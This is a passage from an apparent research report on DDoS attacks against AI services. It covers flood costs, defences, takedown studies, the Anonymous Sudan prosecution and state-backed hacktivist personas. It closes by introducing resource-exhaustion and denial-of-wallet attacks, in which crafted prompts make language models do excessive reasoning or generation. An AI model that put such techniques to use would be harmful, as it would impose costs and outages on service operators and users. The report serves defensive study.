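A flood can be expensive even if the service stays up. Peterson tested Rapper Bot during his interview with Foltz and estimated that 30 seconds at a little over two terabits per second might cost a website owner between $500 and $10,000. Two terabits per second for half a minute is 7.5 terabytes, so his range works out to between about seven cents and $1.33 per gigabyte. The low end is realistic for data leaving a cloud server, but the high end seems steep. Peterson also assumed that the victim paid for incoming data,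 which large cloud companies often don't charge for.

Losses can still be large over a longer campaign. A financial services company told Peterson that KimWolf attacks had cost it more than $4 million. Several other victims reported losses of at least tens of thousands of dollars.

### Which defences work

Filtering at the network edge works well against network-layer floods. A company such as Cloudflare receives the traffic at data centres around the world, so no single link carries all of it, and drops packets the customer's service does not need. The filter has to be automatic and always on, because most of these attacks are so brief that they may end before an engineer reads the alert.

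Requests that look real are harder to stop. Caching protects pages that are the same for everyone, such as a chatbot's home page, but the network can't use a stored copy to answer a login attempt or a new question, which needs a new answer from the model.

A rate limit on each address would stop a single rented server. But if the attacker spreads 10,000 requests per second over 20,000 proxies, each address sends only one every two seconds. A person opening a web page can send more than that, because the browser requests every image and script separately. A limit strict enough to stop the attack would therefore block many customers, especially those who share an address with colleagues or other users of a mobile network.

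Defenders can also look for patterns that the requests share. CyberCX found that Anonymous Sudan randomised the details of its requests, but in distinct patterns, which suggested that one system was coordinating them. A web application firewall could block such a pattern until the attacker changed it. Lists of open proxies also help, since few people use a chatbot through a misconfigured web server. These lists are much less useful against residential proxies, because blocking an infected device's address may also block a paying customer who shares it.

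Login checks are probably the most useful defence for the model itself. If a service requires an account or a valid API key, it can reject other requests before they reach the GPUs and limit how much each account uses. An attacker then needs many accounts as well as many addresses. Limiting the length of each account's requests and the computation they require raises separate problems.

Attackers can target the login system instead, because checking a password takes real computing work even when the password is wrong. When Anonymous Sudan attacked Riot Games in July 2023, it boasted that "Login is down", and in February 2024 it attacked the login page of the airline Fly Dubai. A service can put a puzzle or a browser test in front of the login page, which stops simple attack programs, but this annoys users and doesn't suit an API, whose legitimate customers are also programs. DeepSeek protected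 existing users by restricting registration, but this turned new users away, so the attackers still achieved part of what they may have wanted.

### Dependence on suppliers

A hacktivist who rents attack capacity needs money and a target but very little skill, because someone else has already found the proxies or infected the devices, written the software and worked out which kinds of flood get past common defences. Groups with no technical members could therefore disrupt a poorly protected AI service, but disrupting a well-protected one would take the kind of planning that Cloudflare saw in Anonymous Sudan's better attacks.

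Customers also depend on suppliers who can cut them off. After Anonymous Sudan attacked Danish targets in early 2023, the group's servers at IBM's cloud business were flagged for abuse and went offline, according to Radware. The group kept attacking, and Radware thinks it probably moved to a "bulletproof" host, one that ignores complaints. Amazon says that in one year it asked more than 2,500 hosting companies and domain registrars to take down over 80,000 machines and domains involved in attacks. It doesn't say how many complied, or how quickly the attackers replaced the machines and domains they lost.

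Suppliers may also drop hacktivists to protect themselves. Foltz and Slaykings tried to keep Rapper Bot small enough to avoid detection, and they barred customers from attacking KrebsOnSecurity, whose author investigates botnet operators. Slaykings wrote of such attacks that "you just get a lot of problems for zero money". Foltz's claim that he suspended the customers who attacked X fits the same policy. Hacktivists want famous victims and wide publicity, so they are risky customers for anyone who hopes to run a botnet quietly for years. Anonymous Sudan avoided this conflict by running its own attack service, but still had to find companies that would rent it servers.

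## What arrests and seizures have achieved

Hosting companies cut off Anonymous Sudan's servers in early 2023, but the group kept attacking. The attacks stopped in March 2024, when the FBI seized the group's servers and police arrested the two brothers accused of running it. Police have also spent years closing DDoS-for-hire services, but the effects have mostly been shorter-lived.

### The case against the Omer brothers

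According to the indictment, the group flooded the web systems of the U.S. Department of Justice on 15 March 2024. The department alleges that the attack seriously disrupted services across its networks, and quotes a post crediting the attack to InfraShutdown, the service the group was selling. Peterson interviewed Ahmed Omer and his brother five days after the attack.

Police arrested the brothers that month, and Krebs on Security (2024) reported in October that they had been in custody since. Estrada, the Los Angeles prosecutor, said they were outside the United States but would not say where, according to Insurance Journal's *Sudanese Nationals Accused in ‘Anonymous Sudan’ Cyberattacks* (2024). The FBI also used a court warrant to seize the servers that launched the attacks and those that relayed commands, The Record reported. The open proxies belonged to strangers, and many presumably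 remained available to other attackers.

The indictment unsealed in October 2024 charges both brothers with conspiracy to damage computers. Alaa faces up to five years in prison on that count. Ahmed also faces three counts of causing damage, one each for Microsoft, Riot Games and Cedars-Sinai. Because the attack on ChatGPT falls only under the conspiracy charge, proving it would not raise either brother's maximum sentence.

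Ahmed could receive a life sentence because of the hospital attack. Under US computer-crime law, deliberately damaging a computer normally carries up to ten years in prison when the harm is serious enough. The maximum rises to 20 years if the attacker tried to cause serious injury, or knowingly or recklessly caused it, and to life if the same is true of a death. Prosecutors applied these provisions to only one of the three damage counts, the one for Cedars-Sinai.

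The indictment does not identify anyone who died or was injured because of the attack. If nobody died, prosecutors would probably have to prove that Ahmed was trying to kill someone, which is much harder than proving that he attacked a hospital. They have some evidence that he wanted to disrupt health care. A year before the attack, he asked in private messages how to find every health site in a country. While Cedars-Sinai was struggling to recover, the group boasted that staff were "trying desperately to fix it" and called the attack "eye for eye". But the targets were a doctor directory and a patient portal, which are odd choices for someone who intends to kill.

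Sentences for selling DDoS attacks have been far shorter than life. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), a study of police action against DDoS-for-hire services, describes a British man who received 21 months on appeal for running a service that customers reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks. An American who helped run another service received three months after pleading guilty and cooperating. Ahmed would probably receive a much longer sentence if a jury convicted him of endangering patients.

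No extradition, plea or trial in the Omer case had become public by December 2026, more than two years after the charges were unsealed. A US court normally cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, so prosecutors may be waiting for another country to hand the brothers over. The allegations about ChatGPT therefore remain untested in court.

### Operation PowerOFF

The action against Anonymous Sudan was part of Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign against DDoS-for-hire services. Police usually seize a service's domain, the web address where customers log in and order attacks, and replace the site with a warning, but the owner may still have the software, the customer list and access to the machines that send the traffic.

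*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the main actions up to December 2024. Ciberia's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation* describes the 2025 action, and Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* gives Europol's figures for 2026.

| Date | Sites that police took down | Arrests | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 15 domains | 3 | |
| December 2022 | 49 domains | 7 | Fake services run by British police |
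| May 2023 | 13 domains | None listed | |
| December 2024 | 27 services | 3 | 300 users identified for further action |
| May 2025 | 9 domains | 4 | |
| April 2026 | 53 domains | 4 | More than 75,000 warnings, 25 search warrants |

These actions produced about one arrest for every eight sites, so most owners lost a web address but were not arrested and could try again.

Police have recently put more effort into reaching the customers of attack services. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake attack services that let people register, then showed them a warning. In April 2026, police in 21 countries sent warnings to more than 75,000 users. Security Affairs reports that police had uncovered three million accounts, so if each belonged to a different person, the warnings reached about 2.5% of account holders.

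No study seems to have measured the effect of the 2026 action yet. Cloudflare recorded a rise in very large floods that spring, but this is weak evidence about whether the action worked, because such floods come from large botnets and most DDoS-for-hire sites sell much smaller attacks.

### How far attacks fell

Collier and colleagues used five years of honeypot records of amplification attacks and the running attack totals that DDoS-for-hire services publish on their own websites. These totals are advertising, but they dropped at the same times as the honeypot counts.

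The researchers then estimated how many attacks to expect each week if the police had done nothing. Their model gives the expected count as e^(a + bt + s + cD), where a sets the starting level, bt is the long-term trend and s adjusts for the time of year. D is 1 while police action may be having an effect and 0 otherwise, so the proportional change in that period is e^c − 1. For the FBI's seizure of 15 domains in December 2018, c was −0.393, which means that for ten weeks attacks were about 32% below the level expected without the seizure.

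In October 2016 HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, closed the section where attack services advertised, after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. Attacks fell by 30% and stayed down for 13 weeks, longer than after any arrest or seizure. Customers apparently needed a well-known place to find sellers, and a replacement took some time to emerge.

Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from publicised court cases. But the largest percentage fall they found came after one: attacks dropped by 40% for eight weeks from late October 2018, when a court sentenced one of the people behind the Mirai botnet. Those eight weeks ended at about the time the FBI seized the 15 domains, so attacks were already well below trend before the seizure, and the model may have split one long decline between two causes.

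Another reason for caution is that the researchers first looked for dips in the data and then compared them with known events. The period they modelled included about a dozen police actions and court cases, so some dips would have fallen near one by chance. Differences between countries make a coincidence less likely. After police closed a service called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany, but the change in Russia was not statistically significant. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, which the researchers attribute to revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

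Advertising also seemed to work while it lasted. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts to tell people in Britain who searched for attack services that DDoS attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while the number on American targets grew faster than before. Vu and colleagues put the cost at only a few thousand pounds, but add that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Such adverts probably work better on a teenager who wants to win a video game than on a hacktivist who already expects to be breaking the law.

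Some of the same researchers helped police test and rank services before the December 2022 seizures, then measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They compared two sets of honeypots, Hopscotch and AmpPot, with attack alerts from the security company NETSCOUT and the totals that 207 services published. Vu and colleagues summarise the effect as a fall of 20–40% that lasted at most about six weeks. The table below gives their model coefficients as percentages, using the same formula, e^c − 1.

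| Attacks counted | Change after December 2022 seizures | 95% confidence interval | Change at Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, amplification | −39% | −62% to −3% | −37% |
| AmpPot, amplification | −43% | −63% to −13% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | −16% | −26% to −4% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | −1% (not significant) | −8% to +6% | −20% |
| Services' own totals | −13% | −20% to −5% | −9% (not significant) |

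The Christmas column weakens the case that the seizures reduced attacks. In the Hopscotch data and NETSCOUT's UDP data, attacks fell by almost the same percentage in 2021, when police had seized nothing, as in 2022. The models are designed to remove seasonal patterns, but two years of data include only two Decembers, too few to establish what is normal for the month. The seizures probably had some effect, because the 2022 fall appeared in every dataset and the 2021 fall did not. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may combine the effect of the seizures with an ordinary Christmas lull.

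The difference between UDP and TCP matters more for AI companies. Amplification relies on UDP, which lets a computer send data without first setting up a connection. Application-layer floods like Anonymous Sudan's usually use TCP, which requires one. The TCP attacks NETSCOUT recorded barely changed after the seizures. The TCP figures also include cruder floods and leave out low-severity alerts, so a small application-layer attack may not appear in them. Still, these studies give little reason to think that closing DDoS-for-hire sites protects chatbots.

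Police pressure may have encouraged attackers to change methods. From March 2019, the services' own attack totals kept growing while the honeypot counts levelled off. Collier and colleagues think sellers were moving from amplification to botnets that sent traffic directly, often in the application-layer attacks that are harder for chatbot services to filter.

### How the services came back

Of the 48 services that police closed in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept their old name and changed only the ending of the web address. Police seized 11 services in May 2023, including nine they had closed before. All 11 came back, typically within two days, and the second round of seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

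Booters that quickly returned at new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than they had at their old ones. The number of attacks still recovered, so much of the business must have gone elsewhere. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the recovery to many smaller services. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, had survived both rounds of takedowns.

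An earlier study, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), used traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction after the December 2018 seizures. One service had already registered a spare domain, which was among the world's million most popular sites within three days of the seizure, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

The 2022 seizures persuaded some owners to leave. Of the 23 services that stayed closed, two offered their domains and software for sale or looked for freelance work, and the rest left quietly. Forum users also became more worried about arrest, and fewer described attack services as legal. These changes could matter more over several years than a six-week fall in attacks, but the researchers had only a small number of posts as evidence.

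Customers are harder to track after a seizure. Vu and colleagues hosted the warning pages on the seized domains, so they could see who tried to visit. About a quarter of the 653,000 visiting internet addresses went to more than one seized site, which suggests that many customers already knew of another supplier. The researchers could not see whether those people then bought attacks from a service police had missed. The attack counts do not separate hacktivists from gamers, or AI companies from other victims. There also seems to be no public record of where Anonymous Sudan's customers went after March 2024.

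### Why Anonymous Sudan stopped and NoName057(16) did not

In July 2025, police in a dozen countries acted against the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) in Operation Eastwood. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that the operation had disrupted more than 100 servers and led to two arrests and 24 searches. Courts issued seven arrest warrants, six of them in Germany for suspects believed to be in Russia. Police messaged more than 1,000 supporters to warn them that they could face prosecution.

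NoName057(16) survived and claimed about 11 successful operations a day over the following winter. The group has an interest in inflating that figure, but even a much smaller number would mean it was still active. By contrast, Anonymous Sudan was active only from January 2023 to March 2024, according to CrowdStrike.

Anonymous Sudan was easier to stop partly because so few people ran it. According to the indictment, the grand jury also knew the identities of two of the three members it did not charge. Both had helped run the attack infrastructure and could probably have rebuilt it, but they had good reason to fear that the FBI would find them.

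Many DDoS-for-hire services also have only one or two operators, so small size alone does not explain the outcome. More than half of the services that police closed in December 2022 returned within days, and that operation included only seven arrests. Others closed for good although nobody had arrested their owners, perhaps because the business was not worth the risk.

NoName057(16) and Anonymous Sudan both needed someone who was free to replace seized servers, so the source of their traffic also matters less than it seems. Police can seize a rented server but cannot easily seize the home computers of NoName057(16)'s volunteers. Those computers get their instructions from a control server, however, and if police seize it, the volunteers' program has no targets until an organiser sets up another. Anonymous Sudan could also replace lost servers, and did so in 2023.

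That makes the organisers' location the most convincing explanation. Police were able to arrest the Omer brothers, but Russia is unlikely to hand over the people named in the German warrants. NoName057(16)'s ties to the Russian state may protect them further. The Webstresser closure also had only a weak effect in Russia, and Collier and colleagues mention the country's approach to extradition as a likely reason.

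An arrest can end one group's campaign without reducing the total number of attacks. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of *Booting the Booters* reports that arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, while seizing infrastructure reduced them for longer. The study measured attacks across the whole market, where customers of an arrested seller can buy from someone else.

Comparing two groups that differ in size, equipment and location cannot show how much each difference matters. Anonymous Sudan's history is a better test, since the group kept operating after losing servers while Ahmed was free, and went silent when police seized its servers and arrested him. An AI company facing a similar campaign can ask a hosting provider to remove the attackers' servers, but this may gain it only a few days unless police can also arrest the people who rent them.

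## State-run groups that pose as hacktivists

American prosecutors allege that NoName057(16), whose organisers are probably in Russia, had direct help from an organisation that Russia's president set up. Western governments have accused Russia and Iran of running or funding several other groups that call themselves hacktivists. Such a group may have far more money, staff and skill than its attack on a company suggests.

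These groups appear in public as personas, which are hacker identities with a name, a logo and usually a Telegram channel. Whoever controls the channel can post as the persona, so a persona may belong to a few friends, a militia or an intelligence service.

### Why governments use hacktivist names

A government that attacks openly invites sanctions or retaliation. If a persona claims the attack instead, the victim has to prove who was behind it before responding. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack on French shops on 11 and 12 October 2026. France publicly blamed Iran four weeks later, which is fast for an official attribution. The method predates its use online. The Washington Institute's *Muqawama Cyber-Surge (Part 2)* found that Iran-backed militias in Iraq had often claimed physical attacks through facade channels, which protected the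 people responsible from prosecution and revenge.

A persona also lets a spy agency boast about its attacks without admitting responsibility. Iran's state broadcaster Press TV called the persona Handala "heroic" in *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026). The United States says Iran's intelligence ministry runs Handala, so the broadcaster may have been praising its own government's work.

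A cause also attracts recruits. According to the Justice Department, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) at times had more than 100 members, including minors, and more than 75,000 Telegram followers. Some members might have refused to knowingly work for Russian military intelligence, which prosecutors say was in charge of the group.

A government agency may invent a persona and have its own staff write the posts, pay and direct outsiders, or leave hackers alone as long as they attack foreigners. Other groups share a government's enemies but have no contact with it. Cyb3r Drag0nz Kurdish, which joined a pro-Iranian coalition in March 2026, was probably one of these, because a persona under Iranian control would be unlikely to turn against Iran. SOCRadar's *Telegram Hacktivist Activity Timeline of Iran* (2026) records that the group did so on 24 March, after Iranian strikes killed six Kurdish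 fighters.

A government may not fully control the hackers who work for it. On 24 August 2026 the Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* announced sanctions on five members of a group that the department says Iran's intelligence ministry directs. Three of them allegedly did most of the group's break-ins, stealing data from American energy, defence, health and financial companies. But some members put their own profits first. Two allegedly stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company, and another took over a wallet holding more than $30,000 in bitcoin.

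Prosecutors had charged four of the five a week earlier in a case about the Mabna Institute, according to Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026). The institute is based in Tehran, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026). The Treasury did not connect the five to Handala or any other hacktivist persona, so the sanctions are evidence of how the ministry works with hackers, but not who runs its personas.

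### What attribution rests on

Attribution means working out who was behind an attack. It usually combines several kinds of evidence, and outsiders can check only some of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared servers and domains | Two personas may have the same operator | Unrelated attackers can rent from the same supplier | Security companies, if investigators publish the addresses |
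| Malware | Two attacks used the same code | Attackers can copy or buy code | Anyone with a sample |
| Language and working hours | Where the operators may live | Both are easy to fake | Anyone, for public posts |
| Leaked internal records | Who employs and pays the operators | The leaker may have altered or forged them | Outsiders, in part |
| Payments | Who funded an attack | Go-betweens can hide the payer | Anyone, for many cryptocurrency transfers; otherwise investigators |
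| Sanctions | A government's conclusion | The evidence is often secret | Very few people |
| Indictments | What prosecutors expect to prove | They give only one side | A court, if the suspect appears |

Technical evidence is most useful for linking attacks to each other. Securonix, a security company, linked attacks on American industrial controllers in 2026 to the persona CyberAv3ngers. It relied on web domains, a cluster of internet addresses and IOCONTROL, a custom malware platform that another company, Claroty, had documented in December 2024. Another company with a sample of the malware could repeat the comparison. But matching code does not show who employs the programmer, and Securonix cited an American government advisory for that.

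Working hours are weaker evidence. Analysts look for activity that follows the office day or public holidays of one country. SOCRadar found that pro-Iranian groups went noticeably quiet on 20 March 2026, when the Persian new year fell on the same day as Eid al-Fitr. Iranian civil servants taking the day off would explain this, but so would Muslim volunteers in any country celebrating Eid.

Leaked records can show who employs the hackers. *The APT35 Dump Episode 4*, by the internet infrastructure research company DomainTools, examines leaked spreadsheets of an Iranian espionage group's purchases, payments and servers. DomainTools used other files in the leak, which recorded staff attendance and daily results, to tie the group to the intelligence arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. If genuine, an attendance log is much better evidence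 of such a tie than the times of Telegram posts. The spreadsheets also list cryptocurrency transaction numbers, which outsiders can compare with public ledgers. A match would confirm that a payment took place but not what it was for, because a forger could copy real transactions into a false file.

### The theory that Anonymous Sudan was a Russian front

In 2023 there were good reasons to suspect that Russia was behind Anonymous Sudan. The group joined a pro-Russian hacktivist campaign soon after it appeared and publicly claimed an affiliation with Killnet, a pro-Russian collective. Some of its posts were in Russian, and CrowdStrike notes that its images sometimes included pro-Russian symbols, though a group that spoke for Sudanese Muslims had no obvious need for either.

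The group's targets were also consistent with Russian control. One of its early campaigns hit Sweden, which was waiting for Turkey to approve its NATO membership. Anger over Quran burnings made that approval harder to get, and Russia stood to gain from the delay. The group also apparently paid for servers and proxies, while many hacktivists used free tools. It therefore seemed more likely that a Russian agency was funding and running the group than that two brothers in Sudan were behind it.

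Peterson considered this theory in a footnote to his affidavit and rejected it, finding that people based in Sudan led the group. His evidence was mostly server logs, emails and other material the group never meant outsiders to see, whereas the evidence for the Russian theory was largely material the group had chosen to publish.

Supporters of the Russian theory also treated related facts as independent evidence. A small group that wants attention has good reason to ally itself with a famous one, and an alliance with a Russian group would probably lead to Russian-language posts, Russian symbols and some shared targets, whether or not a government was involved. The argument from cost failed because the group had paying customers and, according to investigators, cheated its hosting companies.

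Some Russian involvement remains possible. Peterson accepts that Anonymous Sudan may have shared Killnet's ideology and sometimes appeared to act with it. A government could have been among the attack tool's customers without the brothers knowing, and the grand jury could not identify one of the group's alleged members. But neither court document contains evidence that Russia paid for or ordered an attack, and CrowdStrike considers the indictment strong evidence that the group was not a government front. An OpenAI engineer who believed the Russian theory in November 2023 might have searched the company's network for spies, even though the attackers were running a DDoS business.

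### CyberAv3ngers and Iran's Revolutionary Guards

CyberAv3ngers became known in 2023 for attacks on industrial controllers at American water utilities. CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism* reports that CISA and security organisations rejected the group's claim to be hacktivists because its funding and tools exceeded what such groups normally have. A similar argument had led to a wrong conclusion about Anonymous Sudan, but governments later published more specific evidence about CyberAv3ngers.

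*France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the United States offered up to $10 million for information on six IRGC officials it connected to the water attacks. In 2026 American agencies also identified CyberAv3ngers with Shahid Kaveh, an IRGC cyber unit. DomainTools' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* instead describes the persona as a media arm that issues threats and publicises operations for a team within the unit. The same organisation is in charge in both descriptions, but in the second the people who write the posts may not be the ones who break into the controllers.

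The French case of November 2026 is the most detailed in Europe. Hackers had sabotaged refrigeration systems at about 700 shops, causing extensive food losses and at least 15 fires. The French authorities, including the intelligence services, blamed Shahid Kaveh in a five-page report. According to Martin and Poireault, investigators found Farsi words, internet addresses linked to Iran, and tools and servers the attackers had also used to scout other industrial equipment. The methods matched the unit's earlier campaigns. The report named the head of the IRGC's cyber centre and two of the unit's commanders, and prosecutors requested international arrest warrants.

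Farsi words and Iranian addresses alone would not be enough to implicate Iran, since another country's hackers could plant both. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* weighs competing attributions, including to the pro-Russian groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest. The tools and servers are stronger evidence, because an impostor would have needed access to them or a very good copy. Iran, which routinely denies such operations, had not responded by the evening of the announcement.

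### Handala and Iran's intelligence ministry

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian group. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains, two of which carried Handala's name, and that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security was behind all four. The FBI had connected the domains through shared leak sites, Iranian IP address ranges and a common "playbook" of destructive attacks and "faketivist" publicity. SecurityWeek reports that security researchers already regarded Handala as a cover for Void Manticore, their name for a hacking team under the ministry.

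In 2022 the ministry allegedly used one of the other domains to claim the theft of documents from the Albanian government, which had supported an Iranian opposition group. If the same operators ran that site and Handala's, concern for Palestinians was at best one of several causes they adopted as needed. In April, DomainTools' *Handala* (2026) similarly described Handala and two older personas as interchangeable covers for the same capability.

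DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), a broader July survey of pro-Iranian groups, is more cautious and describes formal command relationships as unconfirmed. Shared websites are better evidence of a common operator than of who gives the orders. The Justice Department released the affidavit supporting the seizure, so outsiders can at least read the FBI's reasoning.

The seizure did little to silence Handala. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reported that the persona's website was working again a day later. Within a week, Handala had offered $50 million for the killing of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu. A sponsor can easily replace a domain, and even the persona's name.

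### Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, NoName057(16) and the Russian state

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian woman extradited to the United States, one for her alleged work for CARR and the other for her alleged work for NoName057(16). She pleaded not guilty to both, and the court scheduled trials for February and April 2026.

Prosecutors allege that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, founded, funded and directed CARR. Someone using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which prosecutors associate with at least one GRU officer, told the group's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. The GRU also paid for subscriptions to DDoS-for-hire services. Victims of those attacks could not have told from the traffic that the customer was a military intelligence agency.

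Besides launching DDoS attacks, CARR allegedly damaged controls at public water systems in several American states, spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of water, and caused an ammonia leak at a meat plant in Los Angeles. The US Treasury had already sanctioned two Russians in July 2024 whom it identified as the group's leader and main hacker.

NoName057(16)'s alleged ties to the state are looser. The federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles described CARR as "state-sponsored" but NoName057(16) as "state-sanctioned". Several of the group's members allegedly worked for CISM, an organisation set up on the Russian president's orders in 2018, officially to make the internet safer for young people. CISM employees are said to have helped develop DDoSia and built the network behind it. The volunteers who run the program may not have known about the state's alleged role.

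Outsiders could hardly have discovered this from the attacks. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, tracked the group for about a year and counted more than 3,700 targets, at an average of 50 a day. Most belonged to governments and public bodies in European countries that opposed the invasion of Ukraine, and attacks increased around political and military events. Either a government project or patriotic volunteers who followed the news would produce this pattern.

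Denmark made its own accusation the same month. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, reports that Danish military intelligence blamed Russia for an attack by Z-Pentest on a water utility in 2024 and for one by NoName057(16) during local elections in November 2025. American prosecutors treat Z-Pentest as another name for CARR. According to Energy Daily, the attack on the utility burst water pipes and briefly affected household supplies, and the election attack made the websites of parties and public institutions inaccessible. The Danish finding supports the American one, but allies share intelligence, so the two may rest partly on the same evidence.

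### The mobilisation after the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and hacktivist groups began declaring support for one side or the other within hours. Security Boulevard's *Pro-Iranian Hacktivists Join Nation-State Groups in Targeting U.S., Israel, Others* cites the security company CloudSEK, which counted more than 60 pro-Iranian groups on Telegram. Researchers at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, estimated that there were about 60 groups, including some aligned with Russia, according to TechCentral.ie's *Pro-Russia actors team with Iran-linked hackers in attacks* (2026).

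CloudSEK called this the largest mobilisation of Iranian-aligned hackers ever documented. That is doubtful, because CSIS describes an analysis of more than 178 hacktivist and proxy groups during the 12-day war of June 2025. The counts cover different periods and probably used different definitions, so neither reliably measures how many people took part.

A few groups seem to have carried out most of the attacks. SOCRadar calls DieNet the coalition's main source of attack volume from the first day. On 21 March, DieNet claimed more than 100 attacks on more than 50 Israeli websites, about as many targets as NoName057(16) averages in a day. It also supplied attack capacity to smaller groups, which then claimed attacks under their own names. Sixty names on Telegram may therefore represent far fewer independent attackers. DomainTools gives its highest rating for DDoS volume to DieNet and Keymous+.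 Intel 471's *Israeli, US strikes against Iran triggers a surge in hacktivist activity* (2026) describes Keymous as North African, so one of the busiest groups was not Iranian.

The Iranian state seems to have played little part at first. Bloomberg Law's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reported on 2 March that the state's hacking groups had not played a meaningful role. Iran's internet connectivity had fallen below 4% of its capacity, which made it difficult to direct anyone abroad. CloudSEK concluded that the hacktivists were acting out of ideology, without orders. CSIS, however, describes attacks in the 2025 war as coordinated with military events. Timing alone can't establish coordination, because hacktivists can start an attack on their own after reading about an air strike.

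Russian groups had their own aims. NoName057(16) joined a campaign against Israel on 2 March, but within three weeks it was also attacking Romania and Denmark, where its complaints were about NATO and Danish elections.

### Who runs the 313 Team

No government appears to have publicly identified the people behind the 313 Team, which claimed the attacks on Spotify, Canonical and Bluesky. Malpedia, a reference database on malware and hacking groups, describes it as based in Iraq. DomainTools explains that the number 313 has a meaning in Shia theology and appears in militia culture. Cyble's *Threat Actor Profile* notes that the group has declared its support for the IRGC, Hezbollah and Russia, among others. Intel 471 lists an Iranian group called "UniT 313", which may or may not be the same group.

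All this is evidence of whom the group admires. Its claimed attacks add little evidence about who controls it, since it said it used Beamed, a DDoS-for-hire service, against Canonical, and any customer could have done the same. An Iraqi militia may run the 313 Team, given how militias have used facade channels, and Iran may support the group through that militia. But the theory that Russia was behind Anonymous Sudan also began with declared alliances, so direct Iranian control of the 313 Team remains unproven.

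### What a persona's record reveals about its sponsor

AI companies had become explicit targets by then. On 17 March 2026, the 313 Team and two other groups claimed DDoS attacks on Microsoft services, including its AI assistant Copilot, according to SOCRadar (2026). Two weeks later, the IRGC itself declared Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, the Emirati AI company G42 and many others legitimate targets from 1 April. SOCRadar (2026) reports that the IRGC accused them of helping American and Israeli forces choose targets through AI and cloud services. The threat was partly physical, since the IRGC told employees to leave their workplaces. A state sponsor had now stated a reason for attacking AI companies, whatever the personas' own reasons were.

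A company that judges a persona by its past attacks may decide it needs only good DDoS protection, which could leave it badly exposed if the persona has a capable sponsor. In July 2026 DomainTools rated the Cyber Isnaad Front a moderate threat, mainly for intimidation and publishing personal details. In November the French authorities linked the persona, whose record had given little sign of a capable sponsor, to Shahid Kaveh, the unit they blamed for sabotaging 700 shops.

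AI companies sometimes have better evidence about these groups than a Telegram channel provides. OpenAI reported in 2024 that accounts belonging to CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT about industrial protocols, default passwords and ways to disguise scripts for use after a break-in. Those questions showed an interest in intrusion, which counting DDoS attacks would not have revealed.

Sceptics can argue that most of these groups have shown only that they can launch DDoS attacks, deface websites and exaggerate. DomainTools found little verified evidence of advanced intrusions among the groups it surveyed, and Intel 471 judged the actual damage in the first week of March "likely negligible". One persona, APT Iran, claimed to have stolen 375 terabytes from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, but SOCRadar considered the figure implausible and no independent researcher confirmed it. If companies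 treated every such group as an intelligence service, they would waste money and give the groups the reputation they want.

The sceptics are right about most of the groups. DomainTools profiled 20, and governments have publicly tied at least three of them to a state: Handala, the Cyber Isnaad Front and NoName057(16). But the French link became public only after the sabotage, so a company cannot safely assume that the other 17 are independent. A DDoS attack by any of them is still weak evidence of an attempted theft, because a government that wanted an AI company's secrets would have good reason to take them quietly rather than reveal its interest through a persona.

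## Experiments on prompts that exhaust AI services or their budgets

A flood overwhelms a service by sending it too many requests. Researchers have also tested attacks in which each request makes an AI model do far more work than usual, so a few hundred might have the effect of a flood. In a resource-exhaustion attack, the extra work slows or stops the service. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's computing bill, whether or not the service slows or stops.

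### Why some requests cost far more than others

A language model's work depends on how much text it reads and writes, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a web server does much the same work each time it sends a page. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) describes two stages. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, which takes more computation for longer prompts. It then produces the answer one token at a time, with another full pass for each token, while the GPU keeps a working record of the text so far in its memory. An answer of 4,000 tokens therefore needs 40 times as many passes as one of 100 tokens, and it occupies memory for much longer.

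Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which adds to the cost of a reply. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) note in *OverThink* that OpenAI and Anthropic don't show these reasoning tokens to users. A one-line reply may follow thousands of hidden tokens, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost.

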